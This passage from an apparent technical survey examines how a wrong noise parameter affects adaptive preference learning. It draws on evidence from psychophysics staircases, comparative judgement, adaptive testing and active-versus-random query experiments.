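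The learner's belief in the true price can even fall as its offers approach that price. For p = 0.7, the logarithm of the true price's probability density falls on average whenever the real chance of a correct answer is below 60 per cent. With β = 0.5 per dollar, this happens at every offer within 84 cents of the true price.

Frazier and colleagues keep the simple update but make each answer reliable enough to justify it. The learner repeats the same question until a statistical test gives a clear direction, then updates once. The test counts acceptances minus refusals and stops after m answers if the size of this difference reaches

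√(2m(ln(m + 1) − ln γ)).

The final direction is then right with probability at least 1 − γ/2, unless the question is an exact tie. The error shrinks exponentially in the number of different questions, but the number of repeats rises steeply near the tie. With γ = 0.2 and β = 0.5, and if the difference grows at its average rate, the test needs about 50 answers when the offer is $2 from the true price and about 8,500 when it is 20 cents away. Frazier and colleagues prove that the error falls almost as fast as 1/√T, where T is the total number of answers, including repeats.

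The proof assumes that answers to a repeated question are independent. This assumption suits a computer simulation better than a person, who may remember the previous answer. Rodriguez and Ludkovski (2017), in *Generalized Probabilistic Bisection for Stochastic Root-Finding*, also repeat questions in batches, but use the batches to estimate how reliable the answers are at each location instead of fixing a minimum reliability.

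Waeber and colleagues' consistency theorem for this repeated-question method requires that the real chance of a correct answer never fall below the assumed chance. As with β̂, underestimating reliability is safer than overestimating it. But as questions get arbitrarily close to a tie, the real chance approaches one half, so any constant assumed chance above one half will be too high for some questions unless the learner repeats them.

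### Learning from the data that beliefs generate

An adaptive learner chooses questions based on its beliefs, then updates those beliefs from the answers. In 2016 the economists Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo described where such a process can settle, and called these outcomes Berk–Nash equilibria. In equilibrium, people do what seems best given their beliefs, and those beliefs fit the resulting data as well as their model allows. They therefore have no reason to change their beliefs, even if the model is wrong.

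When the learner has the wrong β̂ for the customer, an equilibrium is a price that remains the best-fitting estimate if the learner keeps offering it. An offer at distance d from the true price leads to an estimate at distance d(1 − r). These distances are equal only if d = 0, so the true price is the only equilibrium. A default answer moves the equilibrium to the price the customer accepts half the time, and changing β̂ can't move it back to the true price.

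Even when an equilibrium exists, the learner may approach it slowly or never reach it. Suppose the learner discards its old data and bases each estimate on a large new batch of answers at the latest price. Each batch then multiplies the error by 1 − r. With β̂ = β/4, that factor is −3, so an error of $2 becomes −$6 and then $18. The true price is still the equilibrium, but the estimate moves away from it. A learner that keeps all its answers avoids this, because each new answer has less influence than the last.

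Forgetting can help when β̂ is too high. With β̂ = 4β and batches of ten, the expected error falls to 6 per cent of its initial size after 100 queries, compared with 26 per cent for a learner that keeps everything. But the random error then stays at about 0.24/β, no matter how many more queries the learner makes.

### Several features

With many features, the learner has to find a vector of weights, and the one-dimensional rates may not apply. A similar calculation suggests that the error in each direction also shrinks roughly as n^(−r) if all the questions are near ties, the length of the weight vector is known, and the learner tests every direction about equally often. Directions that the learner rarely tests will improve more slowly. The rates may also not apply if the pool contains no exact predicted ties, or if selection favours questions on one side of the tie.

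If the weights can have any length, a learner whose β̂ is too high can compensate by shortening them, and would then recover the usual rate. Until it does, its steps are too small, as they are for the customer's price. How soon it corrects the length depends on how much information about the length is in the answers it receives.

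## Why answers near ties hide the error

A learner whose weights can have any length can correct for a wrong β̂ by rescaling them, but only if the answers contain information about that length, and answers near ties contain very little. When questions are chosen adaptively, the rule that picks them can also bias an estimate of β.

### How much one answer reveals about β

The Fisher information about β is the squared sensitivity of the choice probability to β, divided by the variance of the answer. With p = σ(βΔ), this is

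[Δp(1 − p)]²/[p(1 − p)] = Δ²σ(βΔ)(1 − σ(βΔ)).

The information an answer gives about β is zero at a true tie and greatest near |βΔ| = 2.4, where the better option is chosen about 92 per cent of the time. This peak is further from a tie than the point where the choice probability is most sensitive to β, because answers to easier questions are less random. For a customer with β = 0.5 per dollar, the information varies with the offer as follows.

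| Distance of the offer from the true price | Customer makes the better choice | Information about β, relative to the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 50% | 0% |
| $0.40 | 55% | 2% |
| $1.00 | 62% | 13% |
| $2.00 | 73% | 45% |
| $4.80 | 92% | 100% |
| $8.00 | 98% | 64% |
| $12.00 | 99.8% | 20% |

Even if the price were known, estimating β with a standard error of 10 per cent would take about 230 answers at the best distance from the price, and about 10,000 at 40 cents from it.

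Ten answers are enough to show the difference. The table gives the probability of one sequence of answers from a person with β = 0.5 and from one with β = 5.

| Ten answers | Probability if β = 0.5 | Probability if β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| At a true tie, any sequence | 0.00098 | 0.00098 |
| At Δ = 1, better option chosen 6 times | 0.0012 | 0.000000002 |
| At Δ = 1, better option chosen 10 times | 0.0087 | 0.94 |

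At the tie, any particular sequence of ten answers has probability 0.5¹⁰ for every β, so the answers don't change the learner's belief about β. At Δ = 1, the noisier person is about 600,000 times as likely as the more reliable person to make exactly six correct choices out of ten, and the more reliable person is about 107 times as likely as the noisier one to make all ten correctly.

### What adaptive offers reveal over time

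An adaptive learner's questions get less informative about β as its estimate of the price improves. With the correct β̂, the squared distance Δ² between the n-th offer and the true price averages about 4/(β²n). Near the tie, an answer's information about β is about Δ²/4, so the n-th answer provides about 1/(β²n) on average.

The sum of these amounts grows only as the logarithm of n. Between the 100th and the 10,000th offer, the learner's precision about the price rises a hundredfold, but its information about β rises by only 4.6/β², as much as ten or eleven offers at the best distance would provide.

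A developer who compares the learner's predictions with the customer's answers may not notice that β̂ is wrong. The learner predicts an even split at a predicted tie whatever its β̂, and it keeps moving its offers towards the price where the split really is even. If β̂ = 4β and the first offer is too high by 1/β, the first 100 offers are too high by about 0.34/β on average. The customer then accepts about 58 of them instead of the predicted 50. With a correct model, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 13 per cent of the time. Yet by this point the learner is badly overconfident about the price.

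An even split in the answers can completely hide a default answer, because a decisive customer with a higher price would give the same split at the offer where the learner settles.

### Slopes fitted to adaptive data

The obvious remedy is to estimate β from the answers. Perception researchers do the same when they measure how the chance of detecting a stimulus rises with its strength. The threshold is the strength a person detects half the time, and the slope of that curve corresponds to β. In a staircase procedure, the experimenter weakens the stimulus after each "yes" and strengthens it after each "no", just as the learner lowers its offer after an acceptance and raises it after a refusal.

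Slopes fitted to staircase data tend to be too steep. At a weak stimulus, the expected answer is "no", which moves the staircase back up towards the threshold. A surprising "yes" moves it further down, and it soon climbs back to the same level and tests it again. The surprising answer is therefore averaged with a later one, while the expected answer is more often the only one recorded at its level.

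In a simplified version, the customer accepts a low offer with probability 0.2, and the learner repeats the offer once, but only after an acceptance. The learner's estimate of the acceptance rate is then 1 after two acceptances, one half after an acceptance and a refusal, and 0 after an initial refusal. Its average is

0.2² · 1 + 0.2 · 0.8 · ½ + 0.8 · 0 = 0.12.

At a high offer that the customer accepts with probability 0.8, the mirror-image rule gives an average of 0.88. A logistic curve through 0.12 and 0.88 is 44 per cent steeper than one through 0.2 and 0.8, so the learner would overestimate β by 44 per cent.

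Psychophysicists have measured the bias by simulating 10,000 staircases per condition and using maximum likelihood to fit the threshold and slope of a curve with the correct shape. After 30 trials with the larger of two step sizes, the median estimated slope was nearly 40 per cent too steep. After 100 trials, it was still about 10 per cent too steep with the larger steps and 20 per cent with the smaller ones. In 50-trial runs with the smaller steps, a quarter of the estimates were more than twice the true slope.

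Steps that shrink during a run are closer to those of a Bayesian learner. With such steps, an exact calculation over every possible sequence of answers gave average curves about twice as steep as the true one for runs of 10, 20 and 30 trials. The longer runs also used larger steps, so this result does not show that the bias lasts forever. Kristensen, Bødkergaard and Bibby (2022) show in *Estimating psychometric functions from adaptive designs* that adaptive designs preserve the large-sample properties of the estimates but introduce a small-sample bias, mainly in the slope.

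This bias, like the one in the marketing dispute, arises because earlier answers influence later questions. Concentrating questions near the threshold makes slope estimates imprecise, but it does not cause the bias. In a control calculation, the staircase set each level as usual, but the experimenter asked a second question at the same level and fitted the curve only to the second answers. The bias disappeared, even though the questions were just as concentrated.

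Knowing the threshold also helps. In the 30-trial staircases, fitting only the slope reduced the bias from 39 to 9 per cent. This supports calibrating β on questions about a reward function that the learner already knows.

Overestimating the slope is the harmful direction of error for a preference learner that fixes β̂ after a short adaptive phase. An estimate of twice the true slope would put the learner at β̂ = 2β, where adaptive offers lose their usual rate of improvement. However, the numbers from staircase experiments may not carry over to preference learning, because an experimenter knows the physical strength of every stimulus, while a preference learner usually has to infer the utility difference. If the learner's weights can have any length, the same bias would make them too long. A learner that uses information gain with several features also chooses questions differently from a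 staircase.

### Inflated reliability in comparative judgement

Some schools and exam boards rank essays by asking judges which of two is better, then use the Bradley–Terry model to fit a quality score to each essay. In the adaptive version, a computer pairs essays that seem similar in quality. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (Kimbell, 2021) describes a system that paired work at random in the first round, then paired pieces that had won equally often for the next three rounds. After that, it chose pairs whose scores implied odds of about 2:1 that one piece would beat the other. Such a pair provides about 90 per cent as much information as an evenly matched one.

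The usual measure of success is scale separation reliability, the estimated share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences in quality:

reliability = 1 − (average error variance)/(variance of the estimated scores).

The spread of the scores takes the place of β here, because consistent judges produce widely spread scores, while judges who answer at random should produce no real spread.

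An extreme case shows how adaptive pairing can stretch the scale. Judges compare randomly paired essays once, deciding each comparison by a coin flip. From then on, the computer pairs winners only with winners and losers only with losers. The winners won every comparison between the two groups, so maximum likelihood puts an infinite gap between them. Later comparisons can't shrink the gap, because an even split among the winners is equally likely whether they are all excellent or all average. Real systems mix the groups again, so the gap stays finite, but some of the early luck can remain in the scores.

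*The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) found in simulations that adaptive pairing could produce a reliability above 0.8 from random data. This cast doubt on some of the high reliabilities reported earlier, such as the 0.97 in *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order* (Whitehouse and Pollitt, 2012) for 564 geography essays ranked by 23 teachers and examiners.

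Vitello and Bramley (2017) then tested real judges in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*. According to *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking*, they used 150 essays of about 500 words from an English exam for 16-year-olds, and separate groups of examiners judged the adaptive and random pairs. They also had every essay in a subset compared with every other, so there was no selection of pairs within that subset.

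| How the essays were paired | Reliability |
|---|---|
| Adaptively | 0.97 |
| Every possible pair, for a subset | 0.82 |
| Non-adaptively | 0.70 |

A reliability of 0.97 implies that 3 per cent of the variation is error, but the full set of pairs suggests 18 per cent, six times as much. The gap between 0.97 and 0.70 is harder to interpret because different examiners made the two sets of judgements. The non-adaptive scores correlated slightly better with the principal examiner's marks for the essays, so the higher reliability did not come with a better ranking.

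*Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024) explains that assessors use the reliability figure to decide how many comparisons they need, so an inflated figure can make them stop too soon. The paper also finds that current methods of penalising extreme scores don't correct the bias adequately. One company made its pairing less adaptive after the criticism, and the largest platform stopped investigating its own adaptive system.

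Apart from the effect of adaptive pairing, measured reliability may be too high when judges have different standards or when the essays vary little in true quality, as Crompvoets, Béguin and Sijtsma note in *On the bias and stability of the results of comparative judgment*.

The parallel with preference learning is weaker than the one with staircases. Reliability summarises a whole set of essays, and often many judges, and is not a parameter of one person's choices. Comparative judgement also gives every essay its own score. In the project Kimbell describes, 3,416 judgements covered 357 portfolios, so each portfolio was compared about 19 times. Under a reward function with four weights, options are much harder to split into groups with an unsupported gap between them, because every comparison can affect all four weights. The danger is greater for a learner that gives each option its own score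 and always pairs the options with the closest scores.

### Adaptive tests that choose overrated questions

Computerised exams can adapt to the student by choosing each question, or item, according to the answers so far. In a common model, a student with ability θ answers correctly with probability

c + (1 − c)σ(1.7a(θ − b)),

where b is the item's difficulty, c is the chance of guessing correctly, and a is its discrimination, which controls how steeply the probability rises with ability. Discrimination corresponds to β, except that every item has its own. The usual rule picks the item with the most Fisher information at the student's estimated ability. Ignoring guessing, the information from an item of matching difficulty is proportional to a².

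Test developers estimate *a* from an earlier sample of students, so some estimates are too high and others too low, and the selection rule favours the high ones. Olea, Barrada and colleagues (2012), in *Computerized Adaptive Testing*, credit van der Linden and Glas with the pioneering work on this problem. In a 2000 study, van der Linden and Glas varied the sample size used to calibrate items from a 100-item English test for Dutch schools. Items calibrated on the smallest samples, especially those of 250, appeared more often at every level of ability. Choosing 20 items from a bank of 1,200 produced a larger average error in ability estimates than choosing from a smaller bank, because a larger bank has more overestimated items to pick from.

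Olea and colleagues extended the work with simulated banks of 197 and 788 items, based on a real English grammar test. They estimated the items' properties from samples of 500, 1,000 or 2,000 simulated people, then tested 1,000 others at each of nine ability levels. With the larger bank and a sample of 500, more than 90 per cent of the items chosen for some of those tested had overestimated discrimination, compared with about half in tests with randomly chosen items.

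The adaptive tests overstated their information by about 30 per cent with samples of 500, and by almost 40 per cent at one ability level. With samples of 1,000, the overstatement was between 12 and 24 per cent for middle and higher abilities. An overstatement of 40 per cent makes the reported standard error about 15 per cent too small. The ability estimates were almost unbiased, and their actual errors did not depend on sample size for students near the middle of the range.

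The same thing can happen when a preference learner chooses among people, feature sets or kinds of feedback with separately estimated coefficients. If 20 people all have β = 1 and the learner's estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.25, the highest estimate is about 1.47 on average. At a predicted tie, the learner would predict more than twice as much information from the person with the highest estimate as that person provides.

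A learner that uses a single β̂ for every question can't select among coefficient estimates, so this problem doesn't arise. The true coefficient may still be lower than β̂, but not because of selection. Test developers can also reduce the problem by calibrating their items on more students before the test, whereas a learner with a new user may have no earlier answers to calibrate on.

Several remedies use separate data for choosing and for measuring. One calibrates the item bank twice, then selects items with one set of estimates and scores the student with the other. Van der Linden and Glas also propose a form of cross-validation in *Cross-validating item parameter estimation in adaptive testing*. The control calculation with staircases removed the slope bias for a related reason. *Ensuring the future of computerized adaptive testing* instead accounts for the uncertainty in each item's estimated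 properties during test assembly.

Olea and colleagues found that selecting items only by difficulty almost eliminated the bias, because this rule ignores estimated discrimination. But the rule also made the ability estimates less accurate. Starting with nearly random choices and gradually giving information more weight reduced the bias without that loss of accuracy.

### Accurate thresholds with the wrong slope

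These biases mostly affect slopes and reported precision, so they matter less if the learner only needs the threshold. Staircases generally locate the threshold well even when the fitted slope is badly wrong, because errors in the curve above and below the threshold tend to balance. Simulations in *Fitting the psychometric function* showed no bias in maximum-likelihood thresholds. In the payment example, the offers approach the true price for any positive β̂ if the noise is symmetric, although this can take a long time.

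Adaptive exams provide similar support. In *The effects of item calibration sample size and item pool size*, simulated students took tests of 10 to 35 items from pools calibrated on 500 to 2,000 people. Estimated abilities correlated highly with true ones as long as the test had enough items. Olea and colleagues still consider adaptive tests more reliable than fixed tests of the same length, even though part of the adaptive tests' reported advantage comes from overestimated items.

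But a wrong slope can also bias the threshold, as *Efficient estimation of stereo thresholds* warns about tests of depth perception, which usually assume the same slope for everyone. In its experiments, the spread of each person's curve, which corresponds to 1/β, ranged from 0.03 to 3.5, more than a hundredfold. Participants chose among two or four alternatives, so someone guessing would be right half or a quarter of the time. The curve therefore lacks the symmetry that keeps a wrong slope from biasing the threshold in the payment example.

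After further simulations, the paper recommends assuming a spread between the 60th and 80th percentiles of the population. This treats the typical person as somewhat noisier than they are, which in preference learning means setting β̂ slightly too low.

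## Experiments that compare active with random queries

A learner with a wrong model can do worse by choosing its questions than by picking them at random. Sloman and colleagues showed this in simulations where learners chose questions by expected information gain. They had to build an error into the model to see the effect, and in most of their tests that error was in the function being learned, not in the noise. Most other direct comparisons of active and random questions also put the error in the function, so they provide mainly indirect evidence about the effect of a wrong β̂.

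### A straight line fitted to a curve

The first test involved no human choices. The learner picked an input between 0 and 100 and observed the value of a quadratic curve plus random noise with a standard deviation of 100. Sloman and colleagues compared learners that fitted a straight line, a quadratic or a cubic, all with the correct noise level. Each learner made 100 queries, and the test was repeated 1,000 times with different curves. Predictions were scored by log loss on inputs drawn evenly from the whole range.

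The active learner improved faster than the random one with the quadratic or the cubic, and both ended at the same loss. With the straight line, the active learner ended up worse than the random one.

A simplified example shows how this happens. Suppose the true curve is 0.1x² for x from 0 to 100. For a learner fitting a straight line, the most informative inputs are the two ends of the range. If it asks only there, it fits the line 10x, which is 250 too high in the middle. If it spreads its questions evenly, it fits the line 10x − 167. The root mean square error over the whole range is 183 for the first line and 75 for the second. More answers at the ends won't reduce the first line's error.

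The bias was larger when the true curve was further from anything the learner could fit. In linear regression the answers don't affect which inputs are most informative, so the learner asked the same questions about strongly and weakly curved functions. Worse questions therefore can't explain the larger bias. In preference learning the answers do affect later questions, so a wrong model can also do harm by leading the learner to choose worse ones.

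### Why assuming more noise closed the gap

Sloman and colleagues then had the learner assume a noise standard deviation of 1,000, ten times the true value. Active and random questions now led to almost the same loss. Either the wider predictions had made the learner less sensitive to its errors, or the different noise level had led it to ask better questions. To tell which, they reused the questions chosen under the original noise level and changed only the noise level used for fitting and prediction.

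| Noise assumed when choosing questions | Noise assumed when fitting and predicting | Active compared with random |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | Worse |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | Almost the same |
| 100 | 1,000 | Almost the same |

The gap closed even with the original questions, so nearly all of the improvement came from the wider predictions.

Wider predictions don't make the fitted line any better, though. If the learner assumes a standard deviation of σ̂ and its line misses the true curve by e, the expected loss is

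ln σ̂ + ½ ln(2π) + (100² + e²)/(2σ̂²).

A larger σ̂ reduces the penalty for e but increases the first term. The formula gives these losses, in nats, for the two lines in the example.

| Assumed standard deviation | Evenly spread questions | Questions at the ends only |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (correct) | 6.30 | 7.69 |
| 1,000 | 7.83 | 7.85 |

The gap almost disappears, but both learners now predict worse than the active learner did with the correct noise level. In this example, the extra noise helps only when the line typically misses the curve by more than 191.

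They measured misspecification by how far the best-fitting model's predictions diverge from the truth, and the largest value they observed fell from 4.44 to 1.85 when the assumed noise rose. But by the same arithmetic, even a perfect curve would score 1.81 with an assumed standard deviation of 1,000. Assuming too much noise therefore helps a learner whose model is very wrong but harms one whose model is nearly right.

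The control also can't show what happens with comparisons. In linear regression, σ̂ doesn't affect which line fits best in the long run, whereas β̂ changes the estimate itself in preference learning with a known unit.

### Choices between gambles

The second test is closer to preference learning. A simulated person could accept or refuse a gamble that wins an amount G with probability p and otherwise loses an amount L. There were 200 random gambles, and the learner asked 100 questions in each of 1,000 simulations. It assumed expected utility theory, in which a person weights each outcome by its probability:

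V = pG^α − (1 − p)L^α.

The learner estimated α, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly the amounts matter. It assumed the person accepts with probability σ(β̂V).

When the simulated people followed this rule, both learners approached the best possible predictions, and the active one got there faster. Sloman and colleagues then switched to people who follow prospect theory, which describes real choices between gambles better. These people distort probabilities, and they multiply losses by a factor Λ between 1 and 2:

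V = w(p)G^α − w(1 − p)ΛL^α, where w(p) = e^(−(−ln p)^γ).

The assumed noise was still correct, with β = β̂ = 1, but no value of α could reproduce the choices. The active learner now ended with worse predictions than the random learner.

Suppose a person with α = 1 and Λ = 2 is offered an even chance of winning $20 or losing $10. The doubled loss offsets the gain, so the gamble is a true tie and the person accepts half the time. Expected utility theory predicts acceptance more often than refusal for every α above zero. A learner that assumed this theory and kept asking about this gamble would therefore push its estimate of α to zero, where the amounts no longer matter. It would then predict an even split for a gamble that wins $60 or loses $10, which the person would almost always accept. Answers to a wide range of gambles would limit this error.

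In a further version, the learner also assumed β̂ = 0.1 although the true β was 1, which reduced the bias. This version combined a wrong β̂ with the wrong theory of value, so it doesn't show the effect of a wrong β̂ alone. The scoring problem from the regression test may also apply. For a gamble with V = 5, lowering β̂ from 1 to 0.1 lowers the predicted acceptance rate from 99 to 62 per cent, and such flat predictions reduce the possible gap between two learners.

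Sloman and colleagues also varied the assumed noise in an artificial yes-or-no problem. The true model was a logistic function of a quadratic, but the learner fitted a logistic function of a straight line. Active queries did worse than random ones at all three assumed noise levels, though the gap was smaller when the learner assumed more noise. The line's coefficients could have any size, so all three versions could fit the same curves. The assumed noise should therefore have mattered only through the prior, which favours some coefficient sizes over others. The researchers picked true curves that the model fitted especially badly, so the size of the gap isn't typical.

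They advise testing the noise model first. If it may be wrong, they suggest either assuming more noise, which weakens the conclusions the learner can draw from limited data, or adding some exploratory questions.

### Errors that add up or offset each other

Tang and colleagues examined why unrepresentative questions sometimes help. Let f* be the true function, f̄ the best approximation the model can make across the test cases, and f̂ what the learner has actually learned. The average squared error over the test cases is

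E[(f̄ − f*)²] + E[(f̂ − f̄)²] + 2E[(f̄ − f*)(f̂ − f̄)].

The first term is the error from the model's inability to represent the truth, which no amount of data can remove. The second is the error from the learner's distance from the best approximation. The last is the amplification term, which is positive when these two errors tend to point in the same direction and negative when they tend to point in opposite directions.

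For a single test case, suppose the true probability of acceptance is 0.60 and the best approximation predicts 0.50. The table compares two learned predictions that are equally far from the best approximation.

| Learned prediction | Misspecification | Estimation | Amplification | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.0100 | 0.0025 | +0.0100 | 0.0225 |
| 0.55 | 0.0100 | 0.0025 | −0.0100 | 0.0025 |

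Luck of this kind can't persist over all the test cases. The best approximation already has the lowest average error of any function in the model, so a learned function from the same model can't beat it. On average, a negative amplification term can cancel the estimation error but nothing more. (A Bayesian learner that averages many functions can end up outside the model, where this limit doesn't apply.)

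Tang and colleagues used the analysis to design an acquisition score that is the product of three factors. The first is expected information gain. The second measures how much the question would make the collected data resemble the test cases. The third is meant to favour questions where the learner's two errors currently add to each other, because an answer there should move the prediction closer to the truth.

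The learner can't observe those errors, so it trains a second model to fit the answers so far while disagreeing with the first, and favours questions on which the two models differ most. The justification for this step is weak, because whether the errors add up depends on the direction of the disagreement, which can't be inferred from its size. If the best approximation is slightly too high and the learned prediction lies far below it, the disagreement is large but the errors offset each other. The paper's proof that a large enough disagreement guarantees errors that add up doesn't account for this case, so support for the method has to come from the experiments.

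They tested it on three problems, none of which involved preferences.

| Problem | What was wrong with the model | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting a curve | A straight line for a quadratic | 10 |
| Locating two sound sources | Wrong source strength and background level | 30 |
| Predicting drug levels in blood | Wrong absorption process, and noise variance twice the true value | 10 |

In the main comparisons, the new score gave the lowest prediction error on all three problems, ahead of both plain information gain and random questions. For curve fitting, plain information gain did worse than random questions whenever the model was wrong, and its results varied widely between runs. When the model was correct, all the methods had similar errors.

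A learner with a wrong model doesn't always need representative questions. On the sound and drug problems, the best-performing method chose the questions that least resembled the test cases. In the payment example, offers at the true tie gave a better price estimate than a representative mix.

The new score was sensitive to its settings. It did worse than random questions when the true curve had an added cubic term and the score gave little weight to representativeness. Some settings also did worse than random questions on the other two problems. The best threshold for disagreement was 0.5 for curve fitting and 10 for drug levels. Tang and colleagues don't yet have a method for choosing it in advance, so a user who doesn't know the true function would have trouble finding the setting that works.

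### Two kinds of noise in moral choices

*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) varied the noise in simulated people's choices between two cases, such as two patients who need the same kidney. Each case had 3 to 15 features with values from 1 to 10, and each simulated person had a random weight for every feature. The learner asked up to 50 questions. The researchers then measured how many of 1,000 new choices it predicted correctly, averaged over 50 simulated people per setting.

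The experiment compared random questions with two active methods. The Bayesian method chose questions by information gain. The other asked about the pair closest to the current boundary between predicted answers, which is the pair nearest to a predicted tie. All three methods estimated the weights with the same linear support vector machine, a classifier that has no β̂. The experiment therefore tests how noise affects the choice of questions more than how a wrong β̂ affects the interpretation of answers.

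One version, called response noise, added a random error with standard deviation σ to each utility difference, so mistakes were most common near ties, as in the logistic rule. The Bayesian method gave better predictions than random questions even when σ was high. At σ = 2, it did so after as few as 20 comparisons. The boundary method kept an advantage only when σ was small, as expected of a rule that ignores how noisy near-ties are.

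In the other version, called preference noise, the person's weights changed slightly at random before each answer. Here, both active methods did about as well as random questions at almost every noise level.

The mathematics suggests a reason. Let x be the feature difference, w* the person's average weights and d the number of features. With response noise, the person chooses the first option with probability Φ(w*·x/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. With the preference noise in these simulations, the probability is

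Φ(√d · w*·x/(σ‖x‖)),

where ‖x‖ is the length of the feature difference. Doubling every difference between two cases doubles the utility difference, but it also doubles the noise. The table shows the effect for four features, σ = 1 and a utility difference of 0.2‖x‖.

| Length of the feature difference | Better option chosen, response noise | Better option chosen, preference noise |
|---|---|---|
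| 2 | 66% | 66% |
| 8 | 95% | 66% |

Information gain favours pairs with large feature differences. A learner that assumes constant noise predicts clear answers for these pairs, but under preference noise the answers aren't clear. No single β̂ can correct this error in the noise model.

The amount of noise may also explain part of the result, since the same σ produces errors of different sizes in the two versions. If feature values are spread evenly from 1 to 10, preference noise with σ = 1 adds an error of about 4 to the utility difference of a typical pair, while response noise with σ = 1 adds an error of 1. A fair comparison would match the number of mistakes, which might remove some of the difference between the two kinds of noise.

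Keswani and colleagues also simulated people who followed if-then rules, combined features or used features the learner couldn't see, while the learner assumed a linear reward. The active methods' advantage over random questions shrank as the mismatch grew. For people who followed if-then rules based on only a few features, the active methods did no better than random questions and sometimes did worse.

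In another test, people changed their weights once, partway through. With five features, the Bayesian method usually recovered and overtook random questions. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 answers, both active methods often did no better than random questions for the rest of the test, and sometimes did worse. The old answers skewed every method's estimates, and the active methods had also used those answers to choose their questions.

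### How often people change their answers

Keswani and colleagues based their noise models partly on a study of kidney allocation. Participants answered 60 comparisons in each of ten daily sessions, and six comparisons appeared in every session. For some of these, 10 to 18 per cent of answers differed from the participant's most frequent choice. Answers varied more on comparisons that participants found difficult.

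If participants had flipped a coin each time, about 38 per cent of ten answers would have differed from the majority choice. Most participants were therefore not close to a tie on these comparisons. Under the logistic rule, departing from the usual choice 10 to 18 per cent of the time corresponds to a βΔ of about 1.5 to 2.2. In this range the choice probability is quite sensitive to β, so repeated questions like these could help a learner estimate it. But they are a weaker guide to how people answer near-ties, which an active learner would ask about much more often.

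The weights fitted to many participants' answers also changed a lot between sessions. This looks like preference noise or a real change of mind, and active questions lost much of their advantage under those conditions. But some of the variation must be estimation error, because 60 answers give only a rough estimate of several weights. The study didn't compare active with random questions, and Keswani and colleagues note that doing so would require new experiments with people.

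### Larger reward models and real preference data

These simulations used small models, and only those of Tang and colleagues are more recent than 2024. B-Pref, published by Kimin Lee and colleagues in 2021, provides simulated teachers for training agents from comparisons. Some teachers pick the wrong option at random, some skip pairs in which neither option is good enough, and some call similar options equal. These teachers violate the plain logistic rule in known ways, so they would suit a test of active querying. However, B-Pref scores the trained agent's behaviour, which depends on the training as well as the reward.

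Zhou and Biyik made the broadest recent comparison of active and random questions. They trained neural-network reward models on 12 control tasks with 60 questions each, using five methods of representing the learner's uncertainty. When they selected questions by information gain, every method did at least as well as it did with random questions. This was not true of all five methods when they selected questions by the entropy of the predicted answer or by disagreement between sampled models.

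This is good evidence for choosing queries by information gain when the noise model is right. The simulated answers came from the same choice rule that the learners assumed, so the learners' main source of error was their approximate posterior. Better reward models didn't clearly lead to better behaviour, since agents trained on the rewards from the different active methods performed about equally well.

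Zhou and Biyik also tried labels from crowdworkers, and none of the five methods predicted them well. They attribute this to differences between the workers' preferences, which a single reward can't represent. If they are right, the error came from assuming one shared reward, and a better β̂ would not have fixed it.

Zhao and Jun report that their methods improved on existing active learning methods in tests on real preference datasets. Their methods compare each pair's estimated utility difference with the uncertainty around it. If the plausible values run from 0.5 to 2.5, it is already clear which option is better, and the learner can stop querying that pair. If they run from −0.2 to 0.4, the range is narrower but includes zero, so the learner should keep querying. Methods that only reduce uncertainty would query the first pair instead.

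This rule makes sense if the choice model is correct, but it would be vulnerable to default answers. Suppose the first of two replies is better by 0.1 and β = 1, so a person without a default would choose it 52.5 per cent of the time. If a default lowers that by ten percentage points, to 42.5 per cent, then after about 180 such answers the learner could rule out an even split and would confidently conclude that the second reply is better. Real datasets may contain such defaults, but testing on held-out answers can't reveal the mistake if they have the same default.

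Active methods can also differ widely on real data. Du and colleagues found that entropy-based selection performed much worse than random selection and that D-optimality performed better.

### Tests that vary only β̂

None of these experiments compares active and random questions while changing β̂ and keeping everything else correct. Sloman and colleagues come closest, but in all their tests with extra noise the learner also had the wrong function. Ghosal and colleagues separated the effect of β̂ on selection from its effect on interpretation, but their learner chose between kinds of feedback. Keswani and colleagues changed the simulated people's noise but not the learner's assumption about it.

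The missing experiment would be simple to simulate. Simulated people would answer according to the logistic rule with a known β, and learners that assume different values β̂ would each be tested with both active and random questions. The scale of the reward would have to be fixed, because otherwise a learner could compensate for a wrong β̂ by rescaling the reward weights. Researchers would also have to score the estimated reward or the decisions based on it, because log loss would combine errors in the reward with errors from predictions that are too flat or too steep.

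The experiment would also have to run longer than existing experiments, which stop after 10 to 100 questions. In the payment example with β̂ four times too high, the adaptive and random learners were about equally accurate after 100 offers, and the adaptive learner was clearly less accurate only in longer runs.
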